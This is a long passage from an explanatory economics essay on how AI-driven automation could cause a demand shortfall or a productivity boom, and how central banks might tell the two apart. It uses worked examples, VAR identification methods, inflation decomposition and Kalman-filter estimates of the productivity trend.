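Suppose installation costs nothing for the easiest task and $100 for the hardest, so that *k* is 100. The ten firms each automate 66.5 percent of tasks, although their combined profit would be highest at 35 percent. As the number of firms grows, their choice approaches 70 percent, twice the jointly best rate. At 70 percent, installation and lost sales use up all the savings, and profits are no higher than before anybody automated. At 35 percent, profits would be about $6 higher per task. A firm that holds back alone still suffers from its rivals' layoffs, so a promise by all ten to stop at 35 percent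 wouldn't last. A monopolist would choose to stop there because it bears the whole loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, which is $31.50 per task with ten firms.

The trap explains why firms might automate too much, but it doesn't by itself create the kind of demand shortfall that worries central banks. In the baseline, every firm makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, and the price falls until they all sell. Lost wages therefore reduce prices and profits. The economists also consider AI that raises output, and they acknowledge that a measure in dollars then understates what people gain from cheaper goods. The trap leads to a shortfall only if prices are slow to fall, as in the bakery town.

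Owners in the baseline also spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of what each automated task saves, $35 out of $70, their spending would replace the lost demand in this example and the trap would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think real owners would spend too little to do this. This is plausible for a single industry, but across a whole economy, money that owners spend or invest outside the industry is some other firm's revenue.

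The model has no central bank, and adding one could change the result. The economists show that a universal basic income wouldn't alter how much firms automate, because it adds the same amount to spending whatever they do. A single rate cut that raised spending by a fixed amount wouldn't alter it either. But if a central bank kept total spending constant no matter how many workers firms replaced, firms would lose nothing from their rivals' layoffs, and 70 percent would also be the best automation rate for them jointly. The trap therefore arises only if monetary policy doesn't fully offset the lost demand.

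The trap should be recognisable in the data, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits but here they would fall amid mass layoffs. That isn't happening so far. Another post on Liberty Street Economics (2026) finds that recent productivity gains at public companies widened profit margins, which is consistent with income shifting to owners but not with firms driving down each other's profits.

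### Workers who still have their jobs

Demand can fall before anyone loses a job, because workers who fear losing theirs save more, especially if they have no insurance against a long spell of lower pay. Economists call this *precautionary saving*. If the workers in the example cut their spending from 90 to 88 percent of their wages, demand falls by another 1.1 and the shortfall grows from 4.3 to 5.4. If they make the same cut while output is still 100 and AI has changed nothing, demand drops to 98.8. This is the opposite of the boom in which people spend gains that haven't arrived.

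Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models this kind of risk for people who move between low-skilled and high-skilled work and can't insure themselves against a bad move. In one scenario, automation makes it harder to move up, old equipment becomes obsolete and few people own the gains. Consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than they would without automation. In another, productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider, and consumption and capital both end up higher. Both also rise substantially if the only change is that AI helps people move up instead of down. Bayraktar's rough reading of US data puts the country near the boundary between the two scenarios.

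These results describe the long run, when prices adjust freely and precautionary saving finances investment in machines. In the short run, firms may not want more machines if customers are buying less, and the saving then leaves goods unsold.

The fall in spending also spreads beyond the industry that adopts AI. When the pandemic closed restaurants, a waiter without pay might skip a haircut, and the barber would lose business even though nothing had happened to the supply of haircuts. Veronica Guerrieri and co-authors studied when a supply shock in one industry can reduce demand in this way. The effect depends on whether the waiter can borrow or draw on savings, and on whether diners who can't eat out spend the money on haircuts instead. Unlike a closed restaurant, an industry that adopts AI keeps producing, and somebody receives the income its displaced workers lost, so the outcome depends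 more on what that person does with the money.

### When a central bank responds

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model this income shift in an economy with a central bank. Workers spend all their wages, while capitalists, who make up the richest tenth, save a larger share of their income the richer they get. AI lets firms give more tasks to machines, which raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. AI would also raise potential output by 10 percent in the long run if everybody stayed employed.

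The economists first assume that the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. Output then falls by 7 percent. Workers spend all their wages, so capitalists and investing firms must buy the rest of output, which is capital's share. At an unchanged interest rate, these purchases stay at 40. They supported output of 100 when capital's share was 40 percent, but they support only 93 when it is 43 percent. Wages fall from 60 to 53. Firms could have used more machines, but they don't invest more because they expect weak sales. Potential output therefore grows less too, so staff who look only at unemployment will underestimate the damage.

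If the central bank keeps everybody employed instead, the same technology produces a boom. The neutral rate rises at first because firms need equipment to take advantage of AI. Once they have it, investment subsides, weak spending by workers matters more, and the neutral rate falls below where it started. If expanding the capital stock is so costly that firms invest slowly, the neutral rate falls from the beginning. In a version where the real return on bonds starts at only about half a percent, the neutral rate eventually falls below zero and the central bank can't cut far enough.

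Keeping everybody employed also causes inflation in the early years. Machines have taken over some tasks, so firms will keep all their workers only if labour gets cheaper relative to what they sell. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. If the central bank doesn't allow this, unemployment will be high while productivity grows fast. Higher inflation therefore doesn't rule out displacement. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, suggests that inflation may also come from firms being less efficient while they reorganise around AI. If share prices are very high at the same time, a crash could reduce shareholders' spending as well.

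Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't forecasting a slump, and the 7 percent figure assumes that workers never save and the central bank never reacts. They also leave out the possibility that AI permanently speeds up growth, which could raise demand.

AI can cause unemployment even if workers and owners spend in the same way. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, use a model with a single representative household and two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. Wages can't fall in the short run, so when that sector needs less labour, some of its workers lose their jobs. A rate cut can bring them back to work, but it also raises spending in the other sector, which has no spare workers, so prices there rise.

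The size of the rate cut needed to restore full employment depends on how AI affects workers. It is 1.48 percentage points if AI makes them more productive at their existing tasks, and 3.34 points if AI takes tasks away from them and raises output by the same amount. In this model firms compete for a fixed amount of capital, so automation makes capital more expensive and raises prices in both sectors. That assumption is more realistic for a year when chips are scarce than for a decade. When AI helps workers instead, falling prices in the AI sector can cancel out rising prices elsewhere, and a central bank that looks only at average inflation will miss the strain.

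Brault and colleagues also warn that holding employment up for long could delay an inevitable move to other work. A central bank that cuts rates by 3.34 points to save jobs in one sector needs some idea of whether those jobs will last.

Lower rates also affect how much firms automate. Using an earlier model, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021) finds that cheap credit can lead firms to invest and automate more, raising output with little effect on inflation or employment. Conversely, after a long period of weak demand, firms may use fewer machines and keep their workers. The shortfall in demand would then appear as poor productivity growth, while unemployment and inflation looked normal. *The Dampened Automation Buffer* (Ferlaino, 2026) argues, however, that this protection for jobs is largely a product of models in which one household both works and owns the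 machines.

### Why the gap might close anyway

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) built several models of this kind to see whether AI could make an economy shrink. Imas concluded that it probably won't, because the conditions required are too extreme. Displacement could still weaken demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. There are three main reasons to expect a smaller shortfall than the models suggest.

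One is that owners and firms may invest the profits. Automation makes capital more useful, and Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that it raises the return on wealth as a result. In the simplest growing version of their model, the return follows the Ramsey rule with an extra term:

return = impatience + coefficient × growth + coefficient × yearly risk of losing a fortune × capital's share of income

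The risk matters because fortunes don't last, so people have to keep rebuilding the stock of wealth, and they do that only for a higher return. The economists set the risk at 4.5 percent a year. With a coefficient of 1, as in the earlier household example, a 10-percentage-point rise in capital's share would raise the return by 0.45 percentage points.

This argument and the idea that inequality lowers interest rates are partly about different rates, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, while the rate on safe assets has fallen. When they add risky capital to their model, automation widens the gap between the two and can either raise or lower the safe rate. The neutral rate that a central bank uses is closer to the safe rate. The model also leaves out the mechanism Mian and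 colleagues emphasise, in which households save a larger share of their lifetime income as they get richer.

High returns don't guarantee enough investment, either. A firm builds a data centre because it expects to sell what the data centre produces, not because its shareholders have saved money. While the investment rush lasts, it can more than fill the gap in demand, as it did in the example with 6 of extra investment. Once it ends, demand will fall short unless the owners find something else to spend on or the interest rate falls.

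Falling prices can also support demand. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, profits rise less and workers can buy more with the wages they have. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI workers apply for the same openings as people. When customers barely respond to lower prices, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment. When they respond strongly, it adds almost nothing, because firms sell enough extra output to need human workers too. AI does about a third of the work in either case, so its share of the work is a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs. But if people come to expect prices to fall across the whole economy, an unchanged policy rate becomes a higher real rate, which discourages spending.

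The third is new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reviews research by David Autor and colleagues which found that most Americans now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, *η* in the layoff trap is greater than 1, automation adds to demand, and firms automate too little. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings, and that new work hasn't always kept pace with displacement over the last four decades. Many of the new occupations also took decades to appear, while a central bank sets interest rates with the next few years in mind.

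## List what each explanation predicts and sort shocks by it

A central bank can't wait decades to see which new occupations appear, so it has to infer what is happening from current data. A sensible first step is to list what each explanation predicts and find where the predictions differ. The table below does this for six situations, two of which involve displacement. In one, the displaced workers could do other jobs if people spent more. In the other, called *mismatch*, their skills or location don't fit the open jobs, so more spending would do little for them.

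*Unit labour costs* are hourly pay divided by output per hour, such as the $2.73 per claim in the insurance office. *Vacancies* are jobs that firms are trying to fill. *Market real rates* are long-term bond yields minus expected inflation. Each entry shows which way the measure would probably move relative to the staff's forecast, before the central bank reacts. One dagger marks a column that does little to distinguish a productivity gain from a demand shortfall, and two daggers mark the least useful columns.

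| Explanation | Output† | Output per hour†† | Inflation†† | Unit labour costs† | Consumption | Vacancies | Market real rates | Rate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen productivity gain | Up | Up | Down | Down | Up | Flat or down | Flat | Cut |
| Expected gain not yet realised | Up | Flat | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up | Raise |
| Displacement with a demand shortfall | Weak, but may rise | Up | Down | Down | Weak | Down | Down, unless investment booms | Cut |
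| Displacement with mismatch | Up | Up | Flat or up | Mixed | Mixed | High despite unemployment | Unclear | Little change |
| Shrinking labour force | Slower growth | Flat or up | Flat or up | Flat or up | Slower growth | High relative to job seekers | Flat or down | Little change |
| Ordinary recession | Down | Down at first | Down | Up at first, then down | Down | Down | Down | Cut |

Output per hour rises after an unforeseen gain and in both kinds of displacement. It may also rise when the labour force shrinks, because the remaining workers have more equipment each. Inflation falls after an unforeseen gain, in a demand shortfall and in a recession. Inflation may be an even weaker signal than the table suggests. In an abstract reprinted by National Affairs, Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi report that inflation responds less to unemployment in US metropolitan areas where firms have adopted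 more robots. If AI has a similar effect, a serious demand shortfall might lower inflation only slightly.

Unit labour costs fall in both a boom and a demand shortfall, so it helps to ask why they fell. Lenzu splits a firm's marginal cost into its productivity and the pressure on its costs, including wages. The fall looks like a boom if each hour produces more while pay grows normally, but if pay has slowed as well, workers may be competing for too few jobs.

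Weak hiring alone is consistent with several explanations. In a speech the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, governor Michael Barr noted that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year, but so had labour force growth. Consumption and market real rates are more useful for telling a boom from a demand shortfall, and vacancies help to tell a shortfall from mismatch.

An unforeseen gain and a demand shortfall both call for lower rates, so a central bank that confuses them will still move rates in the right direction. It would do more harm by cutting rates when people are spending gains that don't exist yet, or when displaced workers can't fill the open jobs. Real episodes can also combine features of different rows. For example, the Chicago Fed's foreseen boom has the falling inflation of the first row but the higher interest rates of the second.

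### From the table to a statistical model

Several shocks hit an economy at once, and their effects can last for years. Economists try to separate them with a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a set of equations that forecasts each variable from recent values of all the variables. A VAR of output and prices, for instance, forecasts this quarter's output from past output and past prices, and does the same for this quarter's prices. The forecasts are never exactly right, and the errors contain the shocks:

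this quarter's data = constant + weights × data from recent quarters + forecast errors

forecast errors = A × shocks

*A* is a grid of numbers showing how much each shock immediately moves each variable. Economists can calculate the forecast errors, but they can't work out *A* from them alone. With output and prices, the errors provide three facts: how much output misses its forecast, how much prices miss theirs, and how closely the two misses move together. *A* has four entries, two shocks times two variables, so economists need one more piece of information. With ten variables, they have 55 facts for 100 entries. The extra assumptions they use to fill the gap are called *identifying restrictions*, and most of the disagreements in this field are about them.

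VARs also need a lot of data. A VAR with nine variables and four past quarters of each has 37 numbers to estimate in every equation. Only 15 full quarters passed between the release of ChatGPT and the end of September 2026. Economists therefore have to estimate these models mostly on data from before the current AI boom, and assume that the economy will respond to AI as it did to earlier technologies.

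### Sign restrictions in a small example

Economists could fill the gap by using the directions of movement that the table predicts. For example, they might assume only that a demand shock moves output and prices in the same direction, while a supply shock moves them in opposite directions.

They start with the forecast errors. In this invented example, output typically misses its forecast by about 1.1 percent and prices miss theirs by about 0.7 percent, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 between them. Many different grids would produce exactly those errors. A computer generates candidates by taking one grid that fits and mixing its two shocks in different proportions, in a way that keeps them uncorrelated. Here are three of them:

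| Candidate | One shock moves output and prices by | The other shock moves output and prices by | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% and +0.5% | +0.5% and −0.5% | Yes |
| B | +0.5% and +0.7% | +1.0% and −0.1% | Yes |
| C | +1.1% and +0.1% | +0.2% and +0.7% | No, neither is a supply shock |

Now suppose output is 0.5 percent above forecast and prices are 0.5 percent below. Under candidate A, a supply shock of typical size explains both gaps, and demand hasn't changed. Under candidate B, a supply shock raised output by 0.8 percent and a fall in demand lowered it by 0.3 percent. The fall in demand also accounts for 0.42 percentage points of the 0.5 percent gap in prices.

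Candidates A and B fit the data equally well and pass the sign test, but under A the economy has had only a productivity gain, while under B it has also had a demand shortfall. Economists try thousands of candidates and report the range of results from those that pass. For a question like this one, that range can easily include both answers.

Adding more variables, such as consumption or real rates, rules out more candidates, but only if economists are confident about the signs, and several entries in the table are "mixed" or "unclear". Wages are an example. In *The Decline of the Labor Share*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020) used signs from a simple model to separate automation from rising profit margins, weaker bargaining power for workers and better investment goods. They concluded that automation was the main reason for the fall in the US labour share, although rising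 margins had played an important role in the previous 20 years. In their online appendix, they consider automation that also raises TFP. Real wages may then rise, which conflicts with the signs they had used to recognise automation.

This could happen with AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that more automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries while reducing labour's share of income. Economists who expected displacement to lower wages could then mistake it for an ordinary productivity gain.

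The method is also better suited to studying slow changes than to making a rate decision. Bergholt and colleagues imposed their sign restrictions on medium-run effects instead of immediate ones. A newer paper, *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026), studies persistent movements in the United States and the large euro-area economies from 1960 to 2023.

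Displacement causes another problem because a VAR of this kind assumes that its shocks are unrelated. In the earlier worked example, AI raised capacity and lowered spending at the same time. A model with one supply shock and one demand shock would represent this single event as two separate shocks that happened to coincide. It would then predict that the fall in demand will fade about as quickly as past ones did, but the weakness could last much longer if income has moved permanently from workers to owners.

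### Long-run restrictions and the dispute over hours

In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Jordi Galí instead assumed that only technology can change labour productivity permanently. A surge in spending might raise output per hour for a while, as staff work harder to keep up, but the effect should eventually disappear.

Suppose a VAR of productivity and hours gives two provisional shocks, which raise productivity by 0.8 and 0.6 percent in the long run. Each is a mixture of the technology and non-technology shocks. The non-technology shock is the combination with no lasting effect on productivity, which is 0.6 of the first minus 0.8 of the second, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The technology shock must be uncorrelated with it, which leaves 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second.

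The same proportions give technology's effect on hours. If the provisional shocks immediately change hours by +0.3 and −0.9 percent, technology changes them by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.3 percent. The assumption was only about productivity in the distant future, not about hours. Unlike sign restrictions, it gives a single answer.

Galí also found, using data from several countries, that hours worked fall when technology improves. This was hard to reconcile with real business cycle theory, which usually predicts that people work more when they become more productive. The finding fits the bakery town, where prices were slow to fall.

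Other economists soon disputed the result. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson kept Galí's long-run assumption but used the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate. With that one change, they found that hours rose when technology improved.

John Fernald thought the reversal came from slow-moving trends. Productivity growth and hours per person in private business were both higher before 1973 than afterwards, partly because so many people had left farming. With a long-run restriction, this kind of coincidence can look like a short-run effect of technology on hours. When he allowed for the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s and the pickup of the mid-1990s, hours fell in the other economists' version too, and by more than in Galí's.

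The dispute matters for AI because the answer depended on knowing when the productivity trend had changed, and it may be changing again.

Even if economists agreed on how hours worked respond to new technology, that wouldn't separate a boom from displacement. If AI takes over tasks and permanently raises output per hour, Galí's method counts it as technology whether or not the displaced workers find new jobs. His assumption that only technology changes productivity permanently may also not hold. A lasting shift of workers between industries or a change in capital taxes can do so too, and so could a surge in data-centre investment that leaves workers with more equipment.

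### Measuring technology directly

Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, avoided long-run assumptions by trying to measure technology itself. They started from ordinary TFP, which also rises when people work harder or use their machines for longer. To remove this, they estimated the following equation for each industry:

output growth = returns to scale × (growth in measured inputs + growth in how hard firms use them) + technology growth

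Suppose a bakery with constant returns to scale bakes 3 percent more bread with 1 percent more hours and ovens. Ordinary TFP has risen by 2 percent. But if the bakers also worked harder, and the extra effort was equivalent to another 1.5 percent of inputs, technology improved by only 0.5 percent. Effort isn't recorded, so the economists used hours per worker as a stand-in, reasoning that a firm in a hurry will ask its staff to work both harder and longer. They then combined the industry results into a measure of technology for the whole US economy. This measure varied only about half as much as ordinary TFP.

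When this measure of technology rose, hours fell within the year, business investment fell sharply and output hardly changed. Hours and investment recovered over the next two years, and output eventually rose by about 1.5 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. Prices fell by about half a percent at first and by about 1 percent in total. The federal funds rate also fell and stayed below normal for a long time. The version published in 2006 reports the same pattern for hours, investment and output.

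This is the best evidence for the table's row on unforeseen gains, because it reaches much the same result as Galí from different assumptions. It doesn't prove that slow-moving prices are the reason, and Basu and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as the time it takes to learn a new technology or to move workers between industries. But they also cite Domenico Marchetti and Francesco Nucci, who applied the same method to Italian firms and had data on how often each firm changed its prices. Better technology reduced the use of inputs only at firms with slow-moving prices. That supports the bakery story and makes it less likely that people were choosing to work less.

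The current AI boom doesn't fit this pattern well, because business investment is rising. One reason may be that the improvements in the study raised productivity almost at once, while firms are now investing in AI gains they expect later. The measure could also be wrong. If a company runs AI agents all night, it uses its computers more without anyone working longer, so some of the extra output could look like better technology.

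### Gains that people see coming

Economists identify news shocks by looking for changes that are weakly related to productivity today but strongly related to productivity later. In *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025) used a VAR with ten US variables from 1984 to 2019. Among the shocks that leave TFP unchanged at first, they picked the one that explains the largest share of its movements over the following ten years. This method is called *max-share identification*.

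TFP barely moved for a few quarters after a news shock, began to rise after two or three years and peaked after about ten. But share prices jumped immediately, and GDP, consumption, investment, employment and inventories all rose well before TFP did.

Employment rises after good news about technology, while hours worked fall after an unexpected improvement. If AI investment is strong but hiring is weak, news alone probably can't explain it. Displacement, a smaller labour force or productivity gains that have already arrived might be holding hiring down at the same time.

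The problem with using this method in 2026 is that it requires some data on later productivity. Until those data exist, Görtz and colleagues point out, a boom caused by news can look just like one caused by demand. Any recent rise in TFP may also come from older technologies. They therefore describe their exercise as a thought experiment about what would happen if AI spread like earlier innovations. There was little rise to study by the end of 2025 anyway. The St. Louis Fed estimated that TFP had grown by an average of 1.11 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT, after adjusting for how hard firms use their workers and equipment, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent.

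People may also have information that the model leaves out. Suppose investors learn in January that a new AI system will make firms more productive a year later, and an economist is using a VAR that includes only output, prices and TFP. Spending and prices rise, which looks like a demand shock. When productivity improves the next January, the VAR counts the gain as unexpected, although investors have known about it for a year. The economist therefore misdates the shock and draws the wrong conclusion about how people respond to unexpected gains.

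Adding share prices helps, because they reflect some of what investors know. But shares also rise when interest rates fall or investors become less cautious, and an economist can't tell from a high price whether investors are right.

### Looking for AI in patents and newspapers

Economists can use patents to identify AI news before it affects productivity. Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, classified 1,165 British patents by hand, trained a simple program on them and used it to find AI patents among about 543,000 filings from 1982 to 2022. Firms may file more patents when they expect the economy to do well, so Evgenidis and Fasianos removed the part of AI patent growth that could be predicted from earlier filings and Bank of England forecasts.

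They used what was left as an *instrument*, a measure that moves with the shock of interest but not with any other shock. If output tended to beat its forecast when this measure was high, they attributed the difference to AI news.

TFP began to rise in the same quarter as a typical AI shock, but took about a year to respond to non-AI patents. At their peaks after the AI shock, TFP was up by 0.15 percent, output and consumption by about 0.3 percent, and investment by 0.6 percent. Unemployment fell, while hours and real wages rose. Evgenidis and Fasianos take this as early evidence that AI's productivity effects are stronger than its displacement effects.

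That may be true of older AI, but it may not apply to the present. The data end in 2022, and about half of the AI patents were for computer vision, with many of the rest for speech recognition. The program also mislabelled 33 of 141 non-AI patents as AI in a test. Since most patents are unrelated to AI, even a moderate error rate could put many ordinary inventions in the AI series. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so it is unclear how much of this "news" the public could have known.

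The model's lack of an interest rate matters more for a central bank. Without one, the model can't show whether unemployment fell because AI created enough demand for workers or because the Bank of England kept spending high enough. The response of inflation is also uncertain. It was close to zero in the main results, but prices fell immediately when the economists identified the shock in another way.

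Reyes (2026) built an index of AI uncertainty from newspaper articles and found that an increase in it lowered share prices, wages and hours but left employment and industrial production close to normal. In *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026), he used an instrument to separate uncertainty about AI from the general tone of AI news, since the two tend to appear in the same articles. If he is right, staff who watch only employment could miss a loss of demand that begins with shorter hours and lower pay. But newspapers may write more anxiously about AI because companies have already begun to cut hours, and the instrument can only partly rule this out.

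A broader index doesn't necessarily help with the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) combines AI patents, investment, capital services and data-centre activity in the United States, and estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation between 2007 and 2025, with a growing effect in recent years. Building a data centre needs electricians and chips now, while a patent may raise capacity years later. An index that combines them can show that AI has been inflationary overall, but central banks would have to separate the components to find out whether this will continue once the new capacity is in use.

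### Splitting inflation into supply and demand

In *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation* (2022), Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed applies the sign test to individual products instead of the whole economy. He divides US consumer spending into 136 categories, such as air travel and new vehicles, and forecasts each month's price and quantity for each category from the previous 12 months of both. If both come in above forecast, or both below, he labels the category demand-driven that month. If one is above and the other below, he labels it supply-driven.

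Suppose households spend half their money on restaurants, 30 percent on clothes and 20 percent on software. In one month, restaurant prices rise by 0.4 percent, clothes prices rise by 0.2 percent and software prices fall by 0.5 percent. Restaurants sell more than forecast at higher prices than forecast, so their price rise is classed as demand-driven and contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points to inflation. Shops sell fewer clothes than forecast at higher prices than forecast, and software companies sell more than forecast at lower prices than forecast, so both price changes are classed as supply-driven and together contribute 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 points. Total inflation is 0.16 percent.

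Shapiro tested the split with shocks that other economists had identified. A surprise monetary tightening of one percentage point on his measure lowered demand-driven inflation by a total of 1.5 points over two years and slightly raised the supply-driven part. A 10 percent rise in oil prices caused by a supply disruption raised supply-driven core inflation, which excludes food and energy, by about 0.15 points over two years. It lowered the demand-driven part by about the same amount, so the total hardly changed. This is encouraging for the AI question because the method detected opposite effects that the total hid.

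Comparing prices and sales by product category could help a central bank tell a boom from displacement if AI affects some products much more than others. A productivity gain should lower prices and raise sales in the categories where firms use AI. If displaced workers are also spending less, prices and sales should both fall at restaurants and hairdressers. The central bank would learn more from this pattern than from total sales and the overall price level.

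But the method can miss a slow change, because it removes whatever past prices and quantities could predict. Shapiro does this deliberately to exclude trends such as improving technology. If AI lowers the price of software by half a percent every month, the forecasts will eventually include that fall, and a month with the usual fall will no longer count as a supply surprise. The fall still contributes to inflation that month, but its label will depend on random movements. The San Francisco Fed's monthly *Supply- and Demand-Driven PCE Inflation* uses a moving ten-year window and labels a category "ambiguous" when its price or quantity is too close to the forecast. This avoids some arbitrary labels, but the method still excludes the trend.

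Each category also gets one label for all of its inflation that month. If software becomes cheaper to produce while laid-off workers cancel their subscriptions, prices will be below forecast for both reasons. If the productivity gain has the larger effect on sales, sales will be above forecast and the whole category will count as supply-driven. If the cancellations have the larger effect, it will count as demand-driven.

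## Estimate the trend in productivity

Shapiro's method deliberately removes slow trends, but if AI is making the economy more productive, a central bank needs to measure a slow trend. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent. This productivity growth is fast, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the figure will probably be revised.

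### How statisticians measure output per hour

The main US productivity figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. According to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the hours worked in these businesses by starting with a monthly survey of the hours employers pay for, subtracting paid time off and adding off-the-clock work. For the self-employed, it uses a survey of households.

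The way hours are counted can change estimates of productivity growth. In November 2026 Britain's statistics office adopted a new method, after finding that its household survey recorded more hours than payroll-based methods. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles explain in *Q3 2026* that productivity growth looks stronger with the new method. Output per hour in Britain was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier, with output up 2 percent and hours down 0.5 percent. The fall in hours could mean that firms needed fewer workers or that they had fewer customers.

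In the United States, recent revisions to productivity growth have come mostly from revisions to output. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported productivity growth of 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The figure is now 1.6 percent, because the bureau halved its estimate of output growth. For the first quarter of 2026, Musalem quoted productivity growth of 0.8 percent in late May. The bureau later lowered that figure to 0.3 percent, then raised it back to 0.8 percent in August. It has since raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

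These are annual rates, so 3.6 percent means that output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in three months, and any error in the quarterly figure is multiplied by about four. Growth over a full year is steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest yearly figure, for the third quarter, which is down from 2.9 percent in the first. Yearly growth has slowed even though quarterly growth has picked up, because two very strong quarters in the middle of 2025 have dropped out of the comparison.

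### Separating technology from equipment and effort

Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because everybody is working harder. Economists separate these with a calculation called *growth accounting*:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in equipment per hour + growth in workers' skills + TFP growth

Suppose output per hour and equipment per hour both rise by 2.5 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income. The extra equipment then accounts for 1 percentage point of the rise in output per hour. If more experienced staff account for another 0.2 points, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1.3 percent. Some of that growth may come from working machines and staff harder, which Basu and colleagues removed from their measure. If this accounts for 0.5 points, technology improves by 0.8 percent.

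Economists subtract the productivity gains that come from using existing equipment more intensively, because those gains can't continue. A bakery can run its ovens for an extra hour each day, but it eventually runs out of hours. New ovens add lasting capacity even if total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't rise, so weak TFP growth doesn't prove that potential output is growing slowly.

In *A Quick Caution in the Productivity Data* (2026), Peter Williams of the research firm 22V used the San Francisco Fed's total factor productivity series to estimate the trend in the United States. He found that productivity growth over the past few years came from more equipment per worker and from heavier use of equipment and labour, which he thought was unsustainable. Federal Reserve research reached a similar conclusion about much of the recent gain, according to International Business Times' *America's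 Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

This is some evidence against a broad demand shortfall, because firms with too few customers normally leave equipment and staff idle. It isn't conclusive, because a firm that lays off some staff and makes the rest work longer would also seem to use its labour more heavily.

### Updating the trend a little at a time

Even perfect productivity data would contain a lot of noise. John Williams of the New York Fed points out that yearly growth has ranged from −2 to 7 percent, around a long-run average of just over 2. A standard way to find the trend underneath is the *Kalman filter*, which revises an old estimate whenever new data arrive:

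new trend = old trend + gain × (actual growth − old trend)

The part in brackets is the surprise. The *gain*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise that goes into the trend. The rest counts as noise.

Suppose forecasters think the trend is 1.5 percent and use a yearly gain of 0.1. The true trend then jumps to 3 percent. With no noise in the data, they see growth of exactly 3 percent every year.

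| Year | Surprise (percentage points) | New estimate of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.65% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.79% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.91% |
| 4 | 1.09 | 2.02% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.11% |

After five years of 3 percent growth, they put the trend at only about 2.1 percent. The error shrinks by a tenth each year, so halving it takes between six and seven years.

A larger gain would be faster. With 0.3, the estimate would reach about 2.7 percent after five years. But suppose the trend is still 1.5 percent and one freak year brings growth of 4.5 percent. A gain of 0.3 would raise the estimate to 2.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a gain of 0.1. The best choice depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. If the trend drifts randomly, then in the long run:

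gain² / (1 − gain) = (typical yearly change in trend / typical yearly noise)²

A gain of 0.1 is right if the noise is about nine and a half times as large as the usual yearly change in the trend. If the noise is 1.5 percentage points, that ratio implies the trend typically moves by about 0.16 points a year.

Williams estimated the gain from US data and found it to be fairly small. The resulting trend estimates closely tracked those of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in the 1970s and of professional forecasters over the past 35 years. Economists built the model more than 20 years ago and it has kept tracking the forecasts since, so the match isn't just the result of fitting a formula to old forecasts. Forecasters don't literally use the filter, but the productivity data seem to explain much of what they believe.

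A central bank can use that to judge how quickly forecasters are likely to change their opinion. The forecasters may still be wrong, because they and the filter can both be slow to adjust, as they were in the 1970s. Forecasters who started from the pre-pandemic average of 1.1 percent, used a gain of 0.1 and then saw three years of 2.5 percent growth would put the trend at about 1.5 percent. That estimate would be reasonable even if a boom had begun in 2023.

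The filter's estimate also doesn't depend on why productivity grew. If firms raise output per hour by dismissing their slowest staff for several years in a row, the estimated trend rises just as it would with better technology.

### Fast and slow periods

The filter in this example assumes that the trend drifts. In US history, productivity growth seems to have jumped between two rates instead, around 3 percent from World War II to the early 1970s and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and around 1.5 percent at other times. A *regime-switching model* assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth period, and estimates the probability of each from the data.

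The main step is Bayes' rule:

new odds of high growth = old odds × (chance of this growth in a high-growth period / chance of it in a low-growth period)

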